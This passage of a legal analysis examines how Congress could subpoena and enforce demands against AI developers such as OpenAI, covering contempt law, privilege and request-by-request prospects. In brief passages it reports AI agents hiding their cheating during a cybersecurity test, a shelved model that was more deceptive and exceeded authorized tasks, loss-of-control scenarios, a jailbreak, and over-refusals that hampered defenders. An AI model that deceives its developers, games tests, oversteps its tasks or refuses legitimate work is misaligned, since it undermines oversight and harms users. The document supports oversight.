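The last major case concerned company records. In 1934 a Senate committee investigating airmail contracts subpoenaed the files of William MacCracken, a lawyer for several airlines. He let some of his clients remove papers, and an executive of one airline tore some up and threw them away. The Senate sentenced MacCracken to ten days in jail. He argued that the Senate could use its power only to make a witness comply, which was impossible for papers that no longer existed. In *Jurney v. MacCracken* (1935), the Supreme Court held that the Senate could also punish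 him for what he had already done. That reasoning could also apply to an executive who deletes messages after a subpoena arrives.

Neither chamber has detained a witness this way since. A trial occupies the whole chamber, and a judge can review the detention if the witness seeks a writ of habeas corpus, as Daugherty did. The House also has to release its prisoners at its final adjournment, so a witness who refuses late in a Congress might serve only a few days. Referring the case to prosecutors was much easier, at least while prosecutors were willing to act.

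Some members would prefer fines, which would avoid the spectacle of an arrest. In July 2024 the House considered fining Attorney General Merrick Garland $10,000 a day for withholding recordings of an interview with President Biden, but rejected the resolution by 210 votes to 204. The Supreme Court has never upheld such a fine, and a company could refuse to pay and leave the House to ask a judge to enforce it. A chamber that fines an AI developer will therefore probably end up in court anyway.

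### The Fifth Amendment

Huang could have refused to answer some questions by invoking the Fifth Amendment, which says that no person "shall be compelled in any criminal case to be a witness against himself". The privilege applies in congressional inquiries if a truthful answer could help prosecutors build a case against the witness, even if the witness is innocent. It does not excuse a witness from every question in advance, and committees usually expect witnesses to appear and invoke it question by question. The Senate therefore had a stronger case against de la Torre, who refused to attend, than it would have had if he had appeared and declined to answer.

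A witness who has properly claimed the Fifth Amendment privilege is unlikely to be prosecuted after a contempt vote. Lois Lerner, an Internal Revenue Service official, told a House committee in 2013 that she had done nothing wrong and then refused to answer questions. The House held her in contempt in 2014, arguing that her opening statement had waived the privilege. The U.S. attorney disagreed and did not take the case to a grand jury.

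By answering "I do not recall," Huang avoided both a refusal and the suspicion that comes with invoking the privilege, but he could face a perjury charge if prosecutors could prove that he did remember. That is hard to prove without documents, which is another reason for a committee to get a company's records before it questions the chief executive.

A company has no such choice, because the Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that a corporation cannot refuse to produce its records on the ground that they would incriminate it. The Court reasoned that a corporation exists because the state has given it special privileges, so the state may check whether it has abused them. The rule also has a practical purpose. Evidence against companies is mostly in their records, and if they could withhold the incriminating ones, the government could hardly enforce any law against them.

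Under *McPhaul*, an executive cannot withhold the records by claiming the privilege for himself. Randy Braswell, the president and only shareholder of two small companies, argued more narrowly that handing over their records would amount to testifying against himself, since it would show that the records existed and that he had them. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four, reasoning that he held the records for the companies and so had to produce them on their behalf. But the Court said that prosecutors could not tell a jury that he personally had produced them. Justice Anthony Kennedy, in dissent, thought it was a fiction to say that Braswell was not being made to incriminate himself.

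An AI engineer's purely personal papers, such as a diary, would raise a different question, because the engineer does not hold them for the company.

### How long refusal can last

Past cases suggest that a determined witness can delay a committee for a year or more, and sometimes for good:

| Witness | Subpoena | Method of enforcement | Result for the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpage's chief executive | October 2015 | Civil suit by the Senate | About 110,000 pages after 11 months |
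| Donald McGahn | April 2019 | Civil suit by a House committee | An interview after 25 months, by settlement |
| Steve Bannon | September 2021 | Prosecution | No testimony; he entered prison after 33 months |
| Peter Navarro | February 2022 | Prosecution | No testimony; he entered prison after 25 months |
| Ralph de la Torre | July 2024 | Referral for prosecution | No testimony at the hearing; no known contempt charge |

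The Backpage case is the best guide to a Senate suit against an AI developer, but getting the documents could take longer than its eleven months suggest. That figure excludes the time the subcommittee spent on its first subpoena. A developer that documented its objections better than Ferrer did would also give a judge more to decide, and might persuade a higher court to pause the order during an appeal, which Ferrer could not do for most of his records.

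If a Senate committee subpoenaed a developer on 1 February 2027 and the case moved as quickly as Backpage's, the main records would arrive in mid-January 2028. That would leave nearly a year before the Congress ended, though much of that time would fall during a presidential election campaign. If a House committee issued a subpoena on the same day and the case moved at the pace of McGahn's, the evidence would arrive in March 2029, two months after the Congress ended. A new House could issue the subpoena again, as the Oversight Committee did in its dispute with Trump's accountants, but only if its majority still wanted the records.

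AI companies work on a much shorter schedule. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. By the time a committee won an eleven-month lawsuit over the testing of one model, the developer could have released several more and changed its tests. Records from the first model would still help Congress decide whether to require outside testing, because they would show how the company behaved when a test went badly. But they would be little help to members who wanted to know whether the company's newest model was safe.

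Delay can hurt the company too. Huang agreed to an interview within a week of the second letter, although a court fight could have lasted well beyond the end of that Congress. Nvidia was already facing bad publicity, and a contempt vote would have brought more. It also needs the government's permission for some of its exports, and The Business Times' *US lawmakers say Nvidia’s Jensen Huang was evasive after denying sharing secrets* (2026) reported that lawmakers were considering tougher controls on its business. An AI developer that sells to federal agencies, or is asking Congress to override state laws, would have similar reasons to cooperate. But those reasons may only be enough to get its chief executive to a hearing. The company might prefer to defend a lawsuit if handing over its internal records would be much more damaging than a day of bad testimony.

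## A subpoena for safety documents, tested request by request

Whether an AI developer would rather go to court than comply depends on what the committee demands. In the hypothetical tested here, the House Energy and Commerce Committee subpoenas OpenAI in February 2027, because the public already knows of one serious incident and one abandoned release there.

The committee has a good claim to jurisdiction over the subject. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, the House referred the FRONTIER Act, a bill to regulate the largest AI developers, to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees. Under the outgoing Congress's rules, the Energy and Commerce chair could issue the subpoena after notifying the ranking member.

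### A purpose drawn from four proposals

A careful chair would put the purpose in the cover letter, in words like these:

> The Committee is considering whether federal law should require frontier AI developers to follow a safety framework, accept outside testing, report dangerous incidents, obtain approval before releasing a model, and keep the ability to shut it down. The Committee seeks these records to learn how well developers' own practices work and what a law would need to add.

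Each part of that statement matches a proposal that members of Congress made in the second half of 2026:

| Proposal | What it would require | What Congress would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Safety frameworks, incident reports and outside verification, without binding federal safety standards | Whether developers follow their own frameworks, and what they leave out of public reports |
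| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Government approval before a developer releases an advanced model | Whether tests can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and how long they take |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies, federal standards, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | What happens between training and release, including use inside the company |
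| AI Kill Switch Act (Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran) | The technical means to slow, suspend or shut down a model, and federal power to order it | How soon developers notice that a model is out of control |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the first three and consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act only on 3 December, according to a release that Targeted News Service carried. All four proposals will lapse on 3 January if Congress has not passed them. That would not weaken the subpoena, because *McGrain* lets a committee investigate without a pending bill. The drafts mainly help the committee explain what it would do with each document. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs,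 2026), Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the wording, "in coordination with committees of jurisdiction", which gives the committee a reason to request documents before the text is final.

Some of the factual questions are very specific. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that the July version of the bill would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would judge whether a developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. A risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The bill itself, *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), leaves much of the method to the verifiers, who would propose their own benchmarks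 when they applied for a license. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules.

Good verification methods may not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a similar plan from OpenAI because its audits and severe-risk evaluations rely on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". If the same is true of the FRONTIER Act, a verifier's approval could mean very little. OpenAI's records would show how its own testers reach their conclusions and how often they disagree.

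The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the means of stopping a model, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could also intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", when a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend, according to *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026). But OpenAI's security team did not connect unusual activity to the Hugging Face breach until 20 July 2026, and before then nobody would have known to order a shutdown. A committee with the full timeline could decide whether the bill should also require better monitoring.

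None of the seven requests covers one important part of the draft SAFE AI Act. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. To evaluate that provision, Congress would need to know how much research OpenAI's models already do unsupervised. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a separate bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would let federal evaluators request such figures, including estimates of work that no human reviewed. The chair could add an eighth request for these figures, but a second subpoena would be better because pertinence is easier to explain under *Watkins* when the subject is narrow.

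### Seven requests and their prospects

The first drafts of the requests are worded broadly. No court has ruled on any of them, so the outcomes below are forecasts of what a judge would order if a court agreed to hear the House's case.

| Request | Link to legislation | Strongest objection | Likely outcome | Narrower wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. All safety policies, current and past | Whether to make safety frameworks binding | Unpublished passages contain trade secrets | Enforceable, almost certainly | Each version that took effect, with the reasons for every major change |
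| 2. Full results of safety tests on GPT-5.6, a released model | Whether outside testers would catch what developers miss | The volume of transcripts | Reports very likely enforceable; every transcript doubtful | Reports, a list of tests run or dropped, and a sample of transcripts |
| 3. The unredacted report on the Hugging Face breach | Which incidents to report, and when to order a shutdown | Attorney-client privilege | Likely enforceable, except perhaps for lawyers' advice | The full report in a reading room, with a reason for each redaction |
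| 4. Tests behind the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | Approval before release, and rules for internal use | No customer ever used the model | Probably enforceable, but without a close precedent | The results and memo behind the decision, and records of any later internal use |
| 5. All employee messages about risk | Whether warnings reach the people who decide | Pertinence and breadth | Doubtful as worded; likely enforceable if narrowed | Messages of named staff about three decisions |
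| 6. Detailed findings on cyber and biological misuse | Which capabilities to restrict, and which safeguards to require | Publication could help attackers | Probably enforceable | Conclusions and scores in writing, methods in a secure room |
| 7. Model weights | Weak; mainly whether to require security or government access | Pertinence, and the risk of theft | Very uncertain; a judge could well refuse | Security records, and supervised testing at the company |

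### Policies and test results

OpenAI would have few grounds for objecting to the first request. In April 2025 it revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The published text doesn't show whether OpenAI has considered doing so. The July FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any significant change to a framework. OpenAI's internal reasons for past changes would help Congress guess how candid those justifications would be. The burden is also small, since California already requires developers to keep unredacted copies for five years.

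The second request concerns GPT-5.6. OpenAI limited public access to it on 26 June 2026 after discussions with the Trump administration, according to a letter from five Democratic senators released by the Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026). When sponsors introduced a transparency bill in March, they said that information about how such models are trained and tested is generally not available to the public (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency*, 2026). The full test results would show the committee which tests OpenAI dropped, how many attempts it took to defeat a safeguard, and whether anyone reran a test after a bad score. Congress could use this to decide whether a verifier should repeat a company's tests or design new ones.

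A demand for every transcript is harder to defend. OpenAI would have to prove under *FTC v. Texaco* that the demand was unduly burdensome, but a judge might well decide that the reports and a sample of transcripts were enough. The committee should choose the sample, because OpenAI could otherwise pick its best results.

### The redactions as evidence

Hawley complained in September that OpenAI had redacted important details from its report on the breach. The July FRONTIER Act would let developers redact their public reports to protect trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. By comparing the redacted and unredacted versions of OpenAI's report, the committee could see what a company removes when it decides for itself, and could tighten those grounds if they proved too broad. That comparison is much of the reason to request the unredacted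 report, and the reason would hold even if OpenAI replied that the published version was long and informative.

The logs would help with another drafting problem. The July bill counts a model's deception of its developer as a reportable incident in some circumstances, but not if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating during a cybersecurity test. The exception probably would not apply there, because the test was meant to measure hacking. But a developer with an incentive to avoid reporting could argue that a broad safety evaluation covers both hacking and deception. The bill also lists "loss of control" as an incident, and details of a real case would help Congress define it.

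Attorney-client privilege is the main uncertainty, since the remark in *Mazars* did not settle whether committees must respect it. OpenAI's claim of privilege would be strong for a lawyer's memo about its liability, but much weaker for the factual parts of a report it wrote for publication. A committee that asked for the complete report and the system logs, but not for legal advice, could postpone the constitutional question.

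### A model that never went on sale

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model did not meet company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

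The company could object that Congress has no authority over a product nobody bought. After *Raich*, that objection is unlikely to defeat a law about models in internal use, and two of the proposals cover such use. The SAFE AI Act would require testing before a developer uses a model internally. The July FRONTIER Act would require a developer's framework to explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally, as well as whether to release it. The committee would therefore want to know whether OpenAI stopped using GPT-6.1 Astra or only stopped planning to sell it.

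The decision is also good evidence about licensing, because a regulator under the MONITOR Act would have to reject some models, and Congress has few examples of a frontier developer rejecting one of its own. Comparing the results for GPT-6.1 Astra with those for GPT-5.6 might show what threshold OpenAI applied, or that it changed the threshold between the two models.

If a company cancels a release for safety reasons and gets a subpoena as a result, the next company may write less down or call its cancellation a business decision. This practical objection deserves more attention than the legal one. Courts do not treat it as grounds for refusing to comply, but it gives the committee a sensible reason to request only the final results and the memo that explained them, and to read both in private.

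### Every message about risk

At a frontier developer, a request for all messages about risk would cover much of what some employees write, including jokes, speculation and complaints about managers. It would also cover political messages. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to support an international effort on tools to slow automated AI development. Messages urging colleagues to sign it would count as messages about risk. If OpenAI handed them over, Congress would learn who had organized to petition it and perhaps who had refused to join. A committee studying test procedures could hardly justify demanding that information under *Gibson*.

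OpenAI still could not be sure of winning on the rest, given *McPhaul* and Judge Collyer's ruling on Backpage's e-mails. The committee would also be taking a risk, because a judge might narrow its demand, as judges narrowed the House's in the *Mazars* litigation. But if Energy and Commerce asked a Senate committee to take over the subpoena, a judge could only enforce it as presented or decline to enforce it under the Senate's enforcement statute.

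Most of what Congress needs concerns three decisions: resuming cybersecurity tests in July 2026 after earlier warnings, releasing GPT-5.6, and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The committee could name the managers, testers and security staff involved in each decision, ask for their messages from the eight weeks before it, and let OpenAI black out the names of junior employees. The chair could explain in a sentence why each set of messages was pertinent. For the tests, the explanation could be that Congress needs to know whether the security team's warnings reached the people who restarted them. If the warnings never reached those people, a law requiring an outside reporting channel might help. Congress might prefer to give someone independent the power to stop a test if the warnings did get through and managers overruled them.

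### Findings that could help an attacker

Legislators need much of the information in a misuse test, and it is safe for them to read. A biological test may give one group of people the model and another only the internet, then compare how far each gets with a task that resembles a step in making a weapon. The July FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with weapons that is not publicly available, so its drafters should want this comparison. They need to know how large the difference was, how many people took part and how closely the task resembled real weapons work. The prompts that worked and the laboratory steps would add almost nothing for them but could help an attacker.

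OpenAI has no well-established right to withhold a document from Congress because it is dangerous. The presumption in *Ashland Oil* and *Exxon* favors the committee, though neither case involved instructions for causing mass casualties. A company could argue that the danger makes a demand for complete files unreasonable when a secure reading room would serve the committee just as well. A judge might be receptive, especially if the committee had refused to discuss security, but would more likely order the company to produce the records after pressing both sides to agree on how.

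The committee could avoid this by dividing the request in two. OpenAI would deliver the conclusions, scores and a description of each test in writing. Committee staff with the right expertise would read the methods in a secure room. For cyber findings, OpenAI could withhold details of flaws in other companies' software until those companies had fixed them, since a leak would hurt those companies most.

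Classified results would have to be handled separately. If a federal agency has classified its tests of an OpenAI model, the company's employees may not be free to send the results to an ordinary committee office. The committee would then be arguing with the administration as well as with OpenAI. Members of Congress can see classified material because they hold office, but their aides need clearances.

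A request about misuse should also cover what the safeguards stop legitimate users from doing. According to the senators' letter, the company that OpenAI's models breached had to use a Chinese model to investigate, because refusals made American models hard to use for that work. Tests for wrongful refusals rarely contain dangerous information, and they would help Congress avoid requiring safeguards that leave defenders worse off.

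### The weights

The best legislative case for demanding weights comes from Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would make developers give a federal testing program whatever it requested, including weights, code and training data, or pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. According to the text on AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the program's stated purposes include giving Congress "the empirical data, lessons, and insights necessary for Federal oversight". Two senators of different parties therefore believe that Congress needs information that only access to the models can provide.

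Their bill, however, would give the weights to a testing program, not to a committee. Energy and Commerce would struggle to run a frontier model or protect it from a foreign intelligence service. The committee can decide whether such a program is worthwhile without holding the weights, just as it can decide how to regulate a nuclear plant without possessing the fuel.

The committee would answer that OpenAI's test results can't be trusted unless someone else can repeat them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes a version of this argument. An auditor who can only send a model questions may miss problems that an auditor with its weights could find, for instance by retraining it slightly to see what its safeguards were hiding. But the paper also discusses technical, physical and legal safeguards for giving auditors this access. Its argument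 supports letting independent experts work on the model at OpenAI at least as well as it supports sending Congress a copy.

No rule exempts weights from a subpoena, and the loose relevance test that Judge Kelly used in the Republican National Committee's case would favor the congressional committee. But a judge would have good reason to demand an unusually clear explanation of pertinence before exposing something so valuable to theft. If Congress leaked the weights, OpenAI might seek compensation under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Supreme Court recognized trade secrets as property that the government may have to pay for. Compensation would not make the weights secret again, so this argument is more likely to help OpenAI reach a settlement with a committee than to stop the committee.

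Records about protecting the weights would be far easier to obtain. The July FRONTIER Act would require a framework to cover the security of the weights and would make their theft a reportable incident. The committee could ask who at OpenAI can copy the weights, whether anyone has tried to steal them, and what the company's security audits found.

### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators already have some of this evidence. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six people from METR access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. More evaluators may soon hold records, because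 the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, as Hashim and colleagues report.

A contract between two private parties does not normally excuse either from complying with a subpoena. METR might welcome a subpoena that let it hand over passages it had agreed to remove. OpenAI could sue METR to block the disclosure, as the Republican National Committee sued Salesforce.

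A subpoena for everything METR holds would be shortsighted. Developers give evaluators access partly because they expect them to keep secrets, and companies could respond by showing METR less. The committee could learn a good deal from a short list of the redactions OpenAI had required, the access it had refused and the reasons it gave. That list bears directly on pending legislation. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) called for a law requiring "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies, and Congress needs to know how the voluntary arrangements have worked before it can write the independence rules.

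Legal scholars have given more thought to this kind of continuing supervision than to congressional subpoenas of AI developers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers routinely report safety-critical information to government, other companies and civil society. "Regulatory Monitors", Rory Van Loo's 2019 article in the *Columbia Law Review*, studies officials, such as bank examiners, whose main power is to obtain information that businesses do not publish. Both approaches would give the government more current information than a subpoena, which might produce year-old test results if the developer contests it. A committee could use a subpoena to find out which information is worth collecting regularly, then draft a law requiring developers to report it.

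### What the administration knows

Federal agencies may hold test results that developers have never seen. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department cited an undisclosed security concern and ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the senators' letter, Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The senators say the concern was later described as a narrow jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after negotiating in private.

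Six days after the order, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the evidence in a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They wanted him to explain the technical evaluations and the red-team reports, which record deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. They also asked who had prepared these documents and whether unrestricted models had the same capability. If those models did, Congress might conclude that the department needed clearer rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous. The members offered to hear the answer in a classified meeting and set a deadline of 26 June. In August the five senators were still asking what standards the administration used.

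The administration has also kept its testing framework secret. Trump's June executive order called for voluntary government review of frontier models before release. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported on 6 October that two Democratic senators wanted to know how the industry had influenced the framework. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Members drafting the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act clearly need the framework, because both bills would replace this voluntary system with a mandatory one.

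A subpoena to Lutnick would have the strongest legislative purpose of any in this subject. Congress delegated the export power his department used, and *McGrain* concerned the administration of a federal department. Yet the subpoena could be harder to enforce than the one to OpenAI. Unlike OpenAI, the administration could claim executive privilege, which protects presidential communications and, less strongly, an agency's internal deliberations. The court would then have to weigh Congress's need for the records against the president's need for candid advice. In 1974 the D.C. Circuit refused to enforce a Senate committee's subpoena for President Nixon's tapes because the committee had not shown that they were critical to its work.

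Enforcement would be harder too, since prosecutors in Lutnick's own administration would handle a contempt referral and the Senate's civil enforcement law probably would not cover him.

Export law offers a partial way around this. The Export Control Reform Act requires officials to give information obtained under the Act to a committee with jurisdiction if the committee's chair or ranking member requests it. None of the nine members who signed the two letters was chair or ranking member of House Foreign Affairs or Senate Banking, the committees that oversee export controls. Democrats will chair both committees starting in January. The provision clearly covers material that Anthropic submitted, but the department may argue that it does not cover the government's own deliberations.

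The committee could also ask Anthropic or OpenAI for their copies of what they exchanged with the government. In 1976 Representative John Moss, whose subcommittee belonged to the committee now called Energy and Commerce, subpoenaed AT&T for letters in which the FBI had asked for help with wiretaps. AT&T was willing to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it on national security grounds. In *United States v. AT&T* (1977), the D.C. Circuit did not side fully with either branch, and set out a procedure in which congressional staff would inspect a sample of the government's memoranda.
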